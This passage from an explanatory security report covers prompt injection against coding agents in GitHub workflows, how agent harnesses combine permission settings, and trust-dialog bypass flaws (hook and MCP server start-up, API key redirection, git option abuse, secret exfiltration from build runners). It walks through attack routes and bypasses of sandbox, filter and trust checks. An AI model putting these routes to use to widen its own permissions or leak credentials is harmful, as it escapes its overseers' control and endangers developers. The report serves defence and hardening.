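OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues came closest to a safe design. One Codex session read the issue and classified it, ordinary code checked the classification, and a second session with a GitHub token applied the label. But both sessions worked in the same folder, so the first could write an `AGENTS.md` file that the second loaded as instructions. The check passed because the classification was fine. OpenAI split the workflow into two jobs with separate copies of the project, made the sandbox read-only and added `AGENTS.md` to the protected files. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that OpenAI hardened its own repository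 and documented the file as an untrusted input, but the researchers warned that other organisations with similar workflows might still be vulnerable.

Novee's tests were demonstrations, but outsiders have tried similar attacks in public repositories, and Microsoft began its research after seeing them. In one attempt, an issue disguised as a feature request on a copy of a documentation project led a bot to propose a page containing malicious code. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which attacks worked.

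### Two failures

In the Gemini CLI case that Daelman reported, the model followed instructions from a stranger's issue. The agent also had more authority than it needed, since sorting issues doesn't require a token that can change pull requests. Either failure could exist without the other. Even if a model refuses every hostile instruction, the broad token remains a risk if the model is replaced or a new attack succeeds. Conversely, a stranger gains little by controlling an agent that has access to nothing valuable.

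Better models help with the first failure, as the results for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 suggest, but a maintainer can't tell in advance which instructions a model will refuse. Maintainers can fix the second failure before an attack if the harness enforces the limits they set. Outbound filters are a weaker substitute. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how researcher Aonan Guan got past all three of GitHub Copilot's runtime protections: removal of secrets from the environment, a scanner for leaked keys and a network firewall.

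Reducing a review agent's permissions doesn't stop it from overlooking a planted flaw. The agent needs to read the code and give an opinion, and the attack uses only that authority. A person therefore still has to review important changes.

### Splitting the job

Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for agents. A workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. An agent that labels issues seems to need all three, unless the maintainers split the work between two jobs, which GitHub normally runs on separate machines.

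| | Reading job | Labelling job |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The issue's title and text | One word from the reading job |
| What runs | An agent or a single model call | A short ordinary script |
| Credentials | A model key used for nothing else | A token that can edit issues |
| What hostile text can achieve | A wrong word, or at worst theft of the model key | A wrong label |

The labelling job compares the word with a fixed list before it uses its token, because a stranger may already have influenced the reading job. Meged similarly recommends that the component using a value check it again in its own context, whatever an earlier component decided.

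The reading job still holds a secret if the agent calls its model with a key stored on the runner. Microsoft advises using a separate key for each workflow, with the fewest permissions possible and alerts for unusual use, which limits the damage if someone steals a key.

The jobs also mustn't share anything except the checked value. OpenAI's first design failed because of a shared folder. A shared cache, where workflows keep files to speed up later builds, can cause the same problem. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a chain of flaws that led from Codex's issue-labelling workflow, through a poisoned cache, towards its published package.

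GitInject didn't test split workflows, so the case for them is based on how they work and on OpenAI's repair. They also don't stop some attacks, such as a stranger running up the model bill. GitHub's option to require a maintainer's approval before an outsider's workflow starts would prevent that, but the process would no longer be fully automated.

Splitting the jobs works best when the reading job returns a short answer. An agent that fixes bugs returns code, and no fixed list can cover every acceptable change. In that case, the privileged job can open a pull request with the code without merging it, and the tests for that pull request can run without secrets. The malicious documentation page that Microsoft saw had reached the pull request stage, and it could have harmed the site's visitors only if a maintainer or an automatic rule had merged it.

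## How are an agent's layers of settings combined?

On a build server, maintainers can write an agent's permissions into the workflow that starts it. On a developer's own machine, the harness gathers settings from several files with different authors. The company's IT department may have installed one, the project's maintainers may have committed another, and the developer may have written a third for a different project months ago. Each file belongs to a scope, the level at which someone makes a setting. The agent's effective permissions are what it is allowed to do once the harness has combined every scope, so no single file shows them.

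### Who writes each layer

Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all rank their scopes. When two scopes give different values for the same setting, the value from the higher-ranked scope usually applies. The ranks below come from Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*, OpenAI's *Config basics* (as of June 2026) and Google's *Gemini CLI configuration* (as of August 2026). Rank 1 is the highest.

| Layer | Who writes it | Who gets it | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI |
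|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's policy | An administrator | Everyone on the managed machines | 1 | Separate limits on the other layers | 3 |
| Command line | Whoever starts the session | That session | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Environment variables | Whoever sets up the machine or session | Programs started there | Varies by setting | Not in the order | 2 |
| Personal file for one project | The developer or the harness | That developer, in that project | 3 | None | None |
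| Shared project file | Anyone who can change the repository | Everyone who clones it | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Profile | The developer | Sessions that select it | None | 3 | None |
| User file | The developer | That developer, in every project | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Organisation's defaults | An administrator | Everyone on the machine | None | 5 | 6 |
| Built-in defaults | The vendor | Everyone | Lowest | 6 | 7 |

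In all three products, the shared project file takes precedence over the user file, so a repository can replace a developer's settings. Claude Code and Codex therefore ignore some or all of a repository's settings until the developer trusts the folder.

Claude Code's personal settings file for a project, `.claude/settings.local.json`, lets a developer override the team's settings, such as the choice of model, without affecting anyone else. Claude Code normally saves "don't ask again" approvals for shell commands there too, so a developer who has never opened a settings file may still have a long list of permissions.

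Administrators' files differ most between the products. Codex reads `/etc/codex/config.toml` near the bottom of its order of precedence, so values there are only defaults. Administrators set limits in a separate file, `requirements.toml`, which can, for example, forbid the setting that turns off approval prompts. Gemini CLI has two system files, one for defaults and one that overrides the user and project files. Environment variables and command-line arguments override both. An environment variable can also change where Gemini CLI looks for the second file, so a developer who controls the environment can point the harness at another file. In Claude Code, a developer's settings files and `--settings` values can't override a managed setting, except for a few keys where a stricter value from a lower scope takes effect. However, a managed choice of model is only a starting default, and a developer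 can use the `--model` flag or an environment variable to switch, for one session, to any model the organisation allows.

### Override and merging

Under override, the harness uses only the value from the highest scope that sets a key. Under merging, it joins the lists from all scopes, so each file can add entries but can't remove another file's.

When more than one layer defines a setting, Claude Code overrides single values, such as the model, and merges most lists. The same block of a file can contain both kinds. For example, `permissions.defaultMode`, which sets how a session initially handles tool calls that need approval, is a single value, while `permissions.allow` is a list.

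*Stop asking me* (2026), a practitioner's guide to these permissions, describes how combining settings can discard a developer's restriction but keep their allow list. Suppose the developer's user file sets the mode to `dontAsk`, in which the harness refuses a call instead of prompting for it. If the shared project file sets a different mode, the project's value overrides it in a terminal session, but the developer's allow list still applies because lists merge.

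Claude Code also has exceptions to both rules:

- `fallbackModel` lists backup models in the order to try them. Because the order matters, Anthropic has the highest-ranked file supply the whole list.
- `availableModels` limits which models people can choose. If the organisation's managed settings define this list, the harness normally ignores entries that developers add. This list really is a ceiling.
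- For some restrictive settings, the strictest value wins whatever its rank. `maxEffortLevel` caps how much reasoning a model does, and the lowest cap applies. If any scope tells the file tools to refuse reads outside the working folders, they refuse, even if the managed settings say otherwise.

Codex uses override for single values such as the model, the approval policy and the sandbox mode. If a project has configuration files in nested folders, the one closest to the working folder takes precedence, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. *Config basics* gives no rule for combining lists of command rules from different layers, so a team can't assume that these lists combine as they do in Claude Code. The limits in `requirements.toml` restrict the values that can be set in the other layers, so a user's approval policy has to be one that the organisation permits.

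Each Gemini CLI setting has its own merge strategy, according to GitCode's *Gemini CLI 配置系统深度解析*, a Chinese-language walkthrough of the source code. By default, the higher layer's value replaces the lower one. Other settings join their lists, join them and drop duplicates, or combine the top-level entries of an object. For example, the list of extra ignore files combines across scopes. Similar-looking lists in a Gemini CLI settings file may therefore follow different rules.

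### Five commands

A small project shows how much the choice of rule matters. Its shared settings file allows `npm test` and `npm run lint` and denies `git push`. One developer's user settings file allows `npm install`, `git commit` and `git push`. The developer has trusted the folder and has no other settings.

| Rule for combining allow lists | Commands that run without approval | Number |
|---|---|---|
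| Override (the project outranks the user) | `npm test`, `npm run lint` | 2 |
| Merging | `npm test`, `npm run lint`, `npm install`, `git commit` | 4 |
| Intersection (only what both files allow) | None | 0 |

Under override, the project's list replaces the developer's, so `git push` is no longer allowed and denying it makes no difference. Merging gives 2 + 3 = 5 commands, and the denial removes one, leaving four. Intersection keeps only commands that appear in both lists, which here means none. If the developer also allowed `npm test`, the intersection would contain that one command, and the other two results would stay the same.

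Claude Code merges, so the answer there is four. Suppose A₁ to Aₙ are the sets of tool calls that each scope's allow rules match, and D₁ to Dₙ are the sets that its deny rules match. Then

effective permissions = (A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ) − (D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ Dₙ)

where ∪ joins two sets. An extra allow list can only enlarge the result, and an extra deny list can only shrink it. The ranks of the scopes don't appear in the formula at all. According to Anthropic, a denial in the user file blocks something the project allows, just as a denial in the project file blocks something the user allows.

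The formula describes what the rules permit in advance, but ask rules and built-in defaults also affect what happens in practice. Ask rules also merge, and they take precedence over allow rules. A developer who chooses "don't ask again" for a command may therefore still see the prompt next time if the project's file has an ask rule for it. In every mode, Claude Code also runs a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `grep`, without a prompt unless a rule or setting restricts them.

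If no rule mentions a command, what happens to it depends on the mode. In Manual mode the harness prompts the user for approval, in auto mode the classifier reviews the command, and in `dontAsk` mode the harness refuses it. Refusal by default makes an allow list work much more like a limit on what the agent can run, but that limit is the combined list from every scope.

The number of rules is also a poor measure of how much they allow. Rules can contain wildcards, so a single user rule for `git *` covers every Git command, including many that its author never thought about.

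Claude Code uses intersection in at least one place. Some hooks send web requests and can insert environment variables, which may hold secrets, into the request headers. According to Anthropic's April 2026 documentation, each hook lists the variables to insert, and a separate setting lists the variables that hooks may use. Claude Code inserts only the variables on both lists. But if several scopes define the setting, Claude Code merges their lists first, so another scope can still add to the permitted variables.

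### A short allow list is a grant

In Claude Code, the project's two-line allow list only means that agents can run the tests and the linter without approval. It does not limit agents to those two commands, though the project's maintainers might think it does. The developer's agent can also run `npm install`, which downloads outside code and may run it. *Stop asking me* makes the same point about a developer's own files, where a narrow allow list for one project does not remove a broad allowance in the user file.

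The mistake is easy to make, partly because the documentation has encouraged it. In April, Anthropic's documentation illustrated the ranking of scopes with a permission that the user file allows and the project file denies. It said the harness blocks the action because the project takes precedence. The harness does block the action, but rank isn't the reason. If it were, a project could cancel a developer's denial by allowing the same command, which it can't. By June, Anthropic had changed the example and added that permission rules "merge across scopes rather than override". Other guides still contain the error. For example, *Claude Code settings.json*, published by the software vendor Morph, says that arrays "are replaced, not appended".

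To narrow what other scopes allow, the maintainers need a deny rule, an ask rule or a hook that blocks the call. An organisation can also make its managed settings the only source of permission rules, so that rules from other scopes are ignored.

Anthropic documents an exception to deny rules for mods, which are add-ons that run inside Claude Code. By default, a mod that the user has installed can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

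A deny rule can also change meaning when someone copies it to another settings file, because a single leading slash in a path refers to a different folder depending on the file's scope. In the shared project file, a rule against reading `/secrets/**` covers the project's `secrets` folder. In the user file, the same rule covers a `secrets` folder inside `~/.claude` and not the one in the project.

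A denial works only in sessions that load the file containing it. Claude Code reads the shared project file from the folder where the session starts, not from the folders above it. The example project therefore gives different results depending on where the session starts, even though nobody edits a file.

| Session | Settings it reads | Commands that run without approval |
|---|---|---|
| The developer starts at the top of the repository | Project and user | 4 |
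| The same developer starts in a subfolder | User only | 3, including `git push` |
| A colleague with no user file starts at the top | Project only | 2 |
| The developer starts a cloud session on the repository | Project only | 2 |

In the subfolder, the agent loses the project's two permissions and its one denial, so it can push code without asking. A cloud session runs on another machine from a fresh copy of the repository, so it doesn't read the developer's user file or local file. Anthropic notes that it doesn't read a policy file on the laptop either, but it does receive policy that the organisation delivers from Anthropic's servers. In this example, the cloud session therefore has fewer permissions. But if the denial of `git push` had been in the developer's own file, the cloud session would have lost it.

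Personal approvals tend to build up as well, and approving one compound command can save up to five rules. Before version 2.1.211, Claude Code kept the local settings file in the folder where the session started. It now normally keeps the file at the top of the repository, but it still reads an old file left in the starting folder and applies the rules from both.

Developers can check the result with `/permissions`, which lists all the permission rules and the file each came from, and `/status`, which lists the settings files the session loaded.

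### A web block made of command names

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex could carry out a social scientist's analysis. In one experiment, the agents had to reproduce published results on immigration and support for social policy. The researchers varied how much of the original material the agents received, from the research question alone to the complete package. Unless the agents had the complete package, the researchers had to keep them off the web, where they might have found the missing material.

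They published their Claude Code settings with the paper. The accompanying guide states two aims, which are to let common development work proceed without manual approval and to block all web access. The file does the following:

- It allows every shell command, and lets the agent read, write and edit files.
- It denies Claude Code's two built-in web tools.
- It denies three shell commands by name, including `curl` and `wget`, two common download programs.
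- It denies access to some sensitive files, such as the folders that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials.
- It turns on the sandbox and lets sandboxed commands run without a prompt.

According to the paper's methods section, the settings permitted only the commands needed to run the analyses locally. But the published file's effective permissions allow every shell command except three excluded by name.

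Denying those names can't block web access by itself. A deny rule for `curl` matches commands that run `curl`, but many other programs can open a network connection. The analyses need Python or R, and a script in either language can request a web page. The command that starts the script looks the same whether or not the script uses the network. Package installers also normally contact outside servers. A complete deny list would have to name every program that can reach the network, including any the agent writes during the session.

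The sandbox closes most of this gap because its network limits apply to programs regardless of their names, so they cover a Python script that a shell command starts as well as `curl`. The published file adds no websites to the sandbox's list of permitted sites. When a sandboxed program tries to contact an unlisted site, Claude Code asks for approval, and nobody was there to give it in these automated runs. Claude Code also adds the file paths in permission rules to the sandbox's limits, so the operating system can enforce the deny rules about SSH keys and cloud credentials on scripts too.

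The result still depends on settings outside this file. The list of permitted websites merges across scopes, so a site that a researcher had allowed in a user file would also be open in this project. If someone has excluded a command from the sandbox, only the permission rules restrict it, and these allow nearly everything. The file's rule against the web-fetching tool removes the tool but adds nothing to the sandbox's list of denied sites. According to Anthropic, a rule that names the sites, or uses a wildcard for all of them, applies to both the tool and the sandbox.

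The paper's results give some indirect evidence that the block worked. With the original analysis code, Claude Code reproduced every published coefficient exactly. Without it, the agent reproduced less than 1% on average, where a coefficient counted only if all three reported values matched. Its score should have been much higher if it had found the archived code online, but it may never have looked. Anyone who copies the file for a different purpose, such as keeping private data on a machine, should rely on the sandbox and treat the three denied names as a supplement.

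### Instruction files from parent folders

Instruction files have scopes too. Claude Code can read a `CLAUDE.md` in the user's settings folder, another in the project, and a personal `CLAUDE.local.md` that stays out of the repository. It also looks in each folder above the one where the session starts. If a session starts in `shop/api`, Claude Code loads the instructions in that folder, in `shop`, and in the folder that contains `shop`, if there are any. An old file in a general work folder can therefore affect every project underneath it.

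The harness adds all of this text to the context, and no file replaces another. If one file has an instruction to write short commit messages and another has an instruction to write detailed ones, the model receives both, and its output may follow either. A rule resolves such conflicts between settings files, but not between instruction files.

These files don't grant or remove any permission, however many of them load. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes instructions in project files as preferences and permission rules as controls. In his view, the most persistent error in current practice is believing that such instructions constrain an agent.

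Instruction files and settings files also treat parent folders differently, so a warning can load without the rule that enforces it. Suppose the example project has a `CLAUDE.md` that tells agents not to push, alongside the deny rule for `git push`. If the developer starts the agent in a subfolder, the instruction still loads from the folder above, but the deny rule doesn't. The agent may well mention that it isn't supposed to push, which would make the missing rule harder to notice.

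Codex reads project configuration from the top of the project down to the working folder, so a value set at the top still applies in a subfolder unless a file closer to the working folder changes it.

### Leaving scopes out

A developer can also limit which scopes the harness reads, using `--setting-sources` in Claude Code to name the ones to load. Anthropic recommends `--setting-sources user` for headless runs in a repository that someone else wrote, because the harness then ignores the project's settings files and its list of MCP servers. This removes the project's restrictions as well as its permissions. In the five-command example, it leaves the developer's three commands and allows `git push` again. Loading only the project's settings would leave two commands and keep `git push` denied.

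Another option, `--bare`, leaves out a repository's hooks, custom commands, subagents, plugins and MCP servers. But it still applies the environment variables in the project's settings and some helper commands for logging in to cloud services.

A project's settings can undo a precaution in the user file. If a developer sets `disableAllHooks` to true in the user file to turn hooks off in every repository, a project that sets it to false overrides it, because the setting is a single value and the project file ranks higher. To turn hooks off reliably for one run, the developer has to pass the setting on the command line, which outranks the project.

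In Codex, marking a project as untrusted makes the harness skip the project's configuration, hooks and rules. User and system settings still load, so the agent keeps any permissions the developer has granted for all projects.

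## When can a repository's own files grant permissions?

Development teams usually want to keep their agent settings in a shared project file in the repository, so that every developer who clones it gets the same allowed test commands, formatting hook and MCP servers without setting anything up. But then anyone who can change the code can also change what the agent does on a colleague's machine.

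Some of these settings run commands without any request from the model, which goes further than skipping a prompt. Hooks do this, as do the entries in `.mcp.json` that start a project's local MCP servers.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three ways a hostile settings file could reach a developer: a pull request that mixes it with useful changes, a repository built as bait, and a company codebase altered through one compromised account. They add that developers tend to see such files as metadata and review them less closely than code. Datadog Security Labs' *Before The First Prompt* (2026) gives two ordinary pretexts, a take-home exercise for a job interview and a sample application from a new vendor, and reports that attackers already use this approach.

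### Workspace trust

Vendors handle this with workspace trust, in which the user states once that a project folder is safe. When a developer first starts an interactive session in a folder, the harness shows a dialog, and the repository's riskier settings are supposed to wait until the developer picks "yes". Claude Code normally saves the answer for that folder, but in the developer's home directory it shows the dialog at every launch.

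A developer who declines to trust a folder can't use Claude Code there at all, according to Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026). Gemini CLI still runs, but with restrictions. Google's *Trusted Folders* explains that in an untrusted folder it connects to no MCP servers, loads no custom commands (not even the user's own) and asks before every tool call, whatever the user has set elsewhere. A developer who only wants to look around unfamiliar code can therefore decline in Gemini CLI, but has a strong reason to accept in Claude Code.

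Claude Code applies allow rules from the shared project file only after the project is trusted, and Anthropic lists a few keys that never take effect from a repository. Allow rules in `.claude/settings.local.json` skip the trust step because Anthropic regards that file as the developer's own. *TrustFall*, Adversa AI's May 2026 report on trust dialogs, points out that the developer may not have created the file, since a repository can include its own copy. Such files also end up in repositories by accident. The security company Apiiro found 104,185 public copies on GitHub, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*.

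### What ran before the answer

A trust dialog can protect a developer only if the harness does nothing risky before the developer answers. Between July 2025 and April 2026, researchers found several ways Claude Code broke this rule, and one in which it followed the rule but misled the user.

| Flaw | Setting involved | What went wrong | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No CVE number | Hooks | The dialog's text suggested that a further question would follow | Commands ran as soon as the developer chose "yes" | 1.0.87 |
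| CVE-2025-59536 | `enableAllProjectMcpServers` or `enabledMcpjsonServers` | The harness started MCP servers before the answer | The repository's commands ran | 1.0.111 |
| CVE-2026-21852 | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` | The harness contacted its model service before the answer | The developer's API key could go to an attacker | 2.0.65 |
| CVE-2026-33068 | `permissions.defaultMode` | The harness chose the permission mode before deciding whether to show the dialog | The dialog never appeared | 2.1.53 |
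| CVE-2026-40068 | A file that Git uses for linked folders | The harness relied on the file's contents to decide whether the folder was trusted | The dialog never appeared, and the repository's hooks ran | 2.1.84 |

Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point found the first three. The Hacker News reported which versions fixed them.

The researchers began with a hook that opened the calculator at the start of a session. The startup dialog said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and the harness did ask each time before running ordinary shell commands. They expected it to ask before running hooks too, but the calculator opened as soon as they accepted the dialog. The harness had loaded everything in the right order, and the fault was in the dialog's wording. Anthropic accepted this at the time. Its advisory, reproduced in Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable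 to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*, attributes the vulnerability to a warning that "did not properly document" what choosing "yes" would allow.

Anthropic responded with a dialog that warned about commands in `.mcp.json`, so Donenfeld and Vanunu looked for a way around it. Claude Code has settings that approve a project's MCP servers in advance, so that team members don't each have to approve them by hand. A repository could turn these settings on for itself. When they tried this, the calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog. Anthropic then changed the harness to start the servers only after the user approves.

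The API key flaw required no command. The environment variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` sets where Claude Code sends its requests, and a project's settings could change it. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the developer's API key, before the developer had answered the dialog. Such a key can also expose colleagues' files, because their keys may share a storage area. The service blocked downloads of files that people had uploaded, but the researchers got around this by having Claude write an identical copy, which they could download.

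Donenfeld and Vanunu report that, since the repair, the harness no longer sends any requests before the developer answers, whereas Adversa AI reports that a repository can no longer set the address at all. If only the first change was made, a repository could still redirect requests once the developer had trusted it.

In CVE-2026-33068, the harness wrongly read a repository's shared settings before deciding whether to show the trust dialog. If those settings requested `bypassPermissions`, a mode that turns off most approval prompts, the harness skipped the dialog, as OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) explains. A repository could therefore disable the check that was supposed to determine whether its settings applied.

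CVE-2026-40068 let a malicious repository pass as a project the user already trusted. Git lets a developer keep several working folders for one repository, and a small file in each records where the shared data is. Claude Code used that file to work out whether it was in a trusted project, but didn't check that the contents were true. According to Corgea's *Claude Code*, an attacker had to know or guess the path of a folder that the victim already trusted. CraftedSignal's *Claude Code Trust Dialog Bypass via Git Worktree Spoofing* (2026) gives the affected versions as 2.1.63 up to but not including 2.1.84.

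### Git's own settings

A repository also contains settings that agent vendors didn't design, such as the configuration file Git keeps for each repository in the hidden `.git` folder. Some of its options name a program for Git to run. One of these, `core.fsmonitor`, is meant for a helper that speeds up Git on large projects by reporting which files have changed. Git starts the helper during routine operations such as `git status`. A coding agent typically checks the status as soon as it opens a folder, because the harness puts the result in the model's context.

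The harness itself runs that Git command, so no tool call exists for the permission rules to check. It also runs outside the sandbox.

Microsoft fixed this problem in its code editor, VS Code, in 2021 by running no Git commands until the user trusts the folder. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Nizry describes finding the same flaw in Claude Code for the software company Sonar. Anthropic first stopped Claude Code from checking Git's status before the trust dialog. Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands too early, and got one of them to start a program through a different option. Two of Claude Code's own settings, for hooks and for a script that supplies the API key, could also run commands before the user answered. Version 2.0.71 fixed all of these problems in December 2025.

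In June 2026, another security company, Manifold, found that an attack using `core.fsmonitor` worked against Claude Code again. It reported related flaws to the makers of seven agents and published them on 1 September under the name GitSpawn. The blogger paddo collected the vendors' responses in *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026).

| Agent | Status in early September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `core.fsmonitor` fixed in 2.1.196; a second route, through a paid cloud review command, still open in 2.1.252 |
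| Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.131.0, with three CVE numbers for three Git options |
| Goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Cursor | Fixed, with no advisory that paddo could find |
| Qwen Code | Accepted by the vendor, but not fixed at 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Not fixed at 1.0.13 |
| Hermes | Not fixed at 0.21.0 |

GitSpawn requires the project folder to arrive with its `.git` directory intact, for example in a zip file or on a shared drive, because cloning a repository doesn't copy the source's local Git configuration. That makes it harder to deliver than the flaws Check Point found, which could be delivered through an ordinary clone. A contractor who receives a client's project as an archive could still realistically be attacked this way.

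paddo tested `core.fsmonitor` on Claude Code 2.1.259 in a headless run and found it closed, but didn't test the cloud review. In paddo's view, the flaw came back because Anthropic removes dangerous Git options one command at a time, so every new feature that runs Git has to repeat the precaution. The cloud review command arrived after the earlier repair and lacked it.

GitLab's *DeepSeek-Reasonix* (2026) supports this explanation with evidence from another agent. Its developers had blocked four dangerous options on every Git call but missed one that was named in a comment in their own code. Blocking options by name isn't enough, because a repository can choose the names of some options. GitLab advises developers to override every relevant option on every call, or to avoid the parts of Git that transform file contents. VS Code's approach doesn't depend on a complete list of options, but it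 protects only people who haven't yet trusted the folder.

Cursor had a similar flaw, and an ordinary clone was enough to exploit it. Its command-line agent can start in a fresh copy of the project, which it set up by running commands from a file in the repository before showing the trust prompt. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification*, Cursor moved this set-up step behind the prompt three days after Manifold's report in July 2026. Cursor then closed the report as having no security impact, partly because the user has to clone or open a hostile repository first. Manifold replied that cloning repositories is what the product is for. After the fix, the set-up step still ran outside the sandbox, even when the user had turned the sandbox on.

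### What a "yes" covers

If the harness loads everything in the right order, the protection depends on what the developer understands the permission dialog to mean. Adversa AI, a security company, tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line agent and GitHub's Copilot CLI. In all four, a repository could define an MCP server and approve it in advance, and the server started as soon as the user accepted the dialog. "Yes" was the default in each, so pressing Enter once was enough to accept it.

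The dialogs gave users different amounts of information. Gemini CLI listed the servers by name, and Cursor's agent mentioned MCP in general terms. Claude Code and Copilot CLI mentioned neither. Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, told Help Net Security (*One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*, 2026) that the tools behaved the same way "but with different user approval messages". Gemini CLI's list is an improvement, but the repository's author chooses the names and could make a hostile server look routine by calling it "linter".

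Claude Code's trust dialog became less informative. Before version 2.1, it warned that `.mcp.json` could execute code and offered a third choice, to trust the folder with MCP servers turned off. The newer dialog asks whether this is "a project you created or one you trust" and adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". An MCP server isn't confined to that folder and can read SSH keys and other projects on the same machine.

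Adversa AI also found that Anthropic guarded some settings more than others. A repository can't turn on auto mode. If it requests `bypassPermissions`, the user now sees a separate red warning with "No, exit" as the default. The settings that approve MCP servers had neither protection, even though a server's program runs at start-up without the model deciding to run it. A repository's allow rules could also approve a particular tool in advance, but the tool runs only if the model calls it.

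Anthropic declined the report. In its view, accepting the dialog means consenting to the project's whole configuration, and code that runs afterwards hasn't crossed a security boundary. It explained the stricter treatment of `bypassPermissions` as an extra layer of defence on a different part of the product. Adversa accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but objects that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog doesn't mention.

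Anthropic's position is consistent with most of its repairs, which fixed things that happened before the user answered the dialog. The exception is the 2025 hooks flaw, for which Anthropic issued an advisory about a dialog that explained too little. The current dialog mentions executing files, which partly answers that complaint. Adversa's case would be stronger with evidence of how users read the new wording, but it offers none. Even so, a developer who reads "execute files here" has little reason to expect a program that starts at once and can reach the whole machine.

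### Settings that arrive later

A developer decides once whether to trust a folder, but the folder's contents keep changing. Immersive Labs, a cybersecurity training company, demonstrated the risk in August 2026 with a copy of a popular web project. In its scenario, a maintainer trusts their own repository and uses Claude Code there for months. A stranger then opens a pull request that adds a `.mcp.json` file, and the maintainer switches to that branch to review it. When the maintainer opens Claude Code, it starts the stranger's server before the maintainer types a request. The attack worked even when the user hadn't signed in to a Claude account.

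Anthropic told Immersive Labs that this was working as designed. It said that trust in a folder extends to content "subsequently checked out into it, including other branches", as it does in VS Code, and that protection against a malicious change to a repository the user already trusts is "outside the threat model of the trust prompt".

Immersive Labs agrees that this matches Anthropic's stated model but argues that the model is wrong, because the dialog treats trusting a repository as the same as trusting every branch that anyone might propose for it. Immersive Labs also considers the comparison with VS Code weak, because opening a file in an editor only displays it, whereas opening an agent can run a program.

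Maintainers often switch to a branch to read its code before deciding whether it is safe to run, and automatic start-up takes that decision away from them. A trust prompt would add little for someone running a stranger's tests, because they have already decided to run the stranger's code.

Immersive Labs suggests that when the user grants trust, the harness should record a fingerprint of each file that can cause code to run, such as the settings file and `.mcp.json`. If a fingerprint had changed by the next launch, the harness would name the file and ask the user to grant trust again. Immersive Labs concedes that some users would click through these prompts, and that an attacker who already had access to the machine could alter the stored fingerprints. Legitimate changes would also trigger the prompt, so a team that often edits its settings would see it often.

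Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 describes a separate approval prompt for the servers in a project's `.mcp.json`, which doesn't appear in some sessions. Immersive Labs saw no such prompt in its demonstration, and Anthropic's reply didn't dispute that. A maintainer therefore can't assume the prompt will appear, and needs to check a pull request for changes to these files before switching to its branch.

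### Runs where nobody can answer

In a headless run, the harness must either trust the folder or ignore the repository's settings. For a long time, Claude Code trusted the folder. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation stated that trust verification is disabled in non-interactive runs, and the current version describes the trust dialog only for interactive sessions. Gemini CLI also trusted the folder automatically until version 0.39.1.

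When someone triggered Anthropic's GitHub Action on a pull request, it fetched the proposed version of the project, which an outsider may have written. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) reports that the action then loaded the project's settings by default and always enabled all of the project's MCP servers. An outsider could therefore add a `.mcp.json` file to a pull request, and its commands would run on the build server with access to the workflow's secrets. According to the advisory that OSV reproduces, the attack also needed a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the action.

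In this case the pull request didn't have to approve its own server, because the action had already approved it. Adversa AI confirmed the effect in its own test repository. Seconds after the workflow started, the runner's environment variables, including a dummy secret the researchers had planted, arrived at a collection address.

A workflow's author makes a kind of trust decision by choosing to run the agent on pull requests, but that decision covers every future pull request, including those from strangers. Loading only the user's settings avoids this problem but also drops the project's own restrictions.

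Until June 2026, `claude mcp list` and `claude mcp get`, which show which MCP servers are set up, could also start servers that a repository had approved for itself, without first asking the user. A careful developer might run these commands to inspect an unfamiliar repository before opening a session there. Classmethod's *Major Updates in Claude Code v2.1.194–v2.1.196* (2026) reports that version 2.1.196 stopped this, and that in an untrusted folder the commands now display "Pending approval".

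That repair covers only two commands in folders that the user hasn't trusted. Once the user has accepted the dialog, a repository can still approve its own servers. Adversa recommended a stricter rule, under which the harness would ignore such approvals in any file inside the project and accept them only from the user, an administrator or the command line. Anthropic has since applied that rule to a different setting, the option values for plugins (installable add-ons). According to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.207*, the harness no longer reads those values from a project's shared settings file.

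## What does an agent pass on to the agents it starts?

Settings files and trust dialogs determine what the first agent in a session may do. That agent can then start subagents, also called children, usually without a dialog. A child's permissions may come from its parent (the agent that started it), from a file that defines the child, or from both, and products combine the two in different ways.

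### Why agents start other agents

A long test log or a search through hundreds of files can fill a model's context with text it won't need again. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* recommends handing such work to a child agent, which reads everything in its own context and returns only a summary. Child agents can also work in parallel, run on a cheaper model, or have fewer tools than the parent.

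In Claude Code, the model usually decides when to delegate by comparing the task with a short description of each available subagent. Subagents can start their own subagents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Up to 20 can normally run at once, and there is no limit on the total in a session. A developer who asks for one feature may therefore end up with many agents, and probably hasn't considered the permissions of each one.

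### What a child can receive

These are Claude Code's defaults, according to Anthropic.

| | What the child gets by default | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | The session's rules | Editing the settings, which affects the parent too |
| Permission mode | The parent's mode | The child's definition, in some cases |
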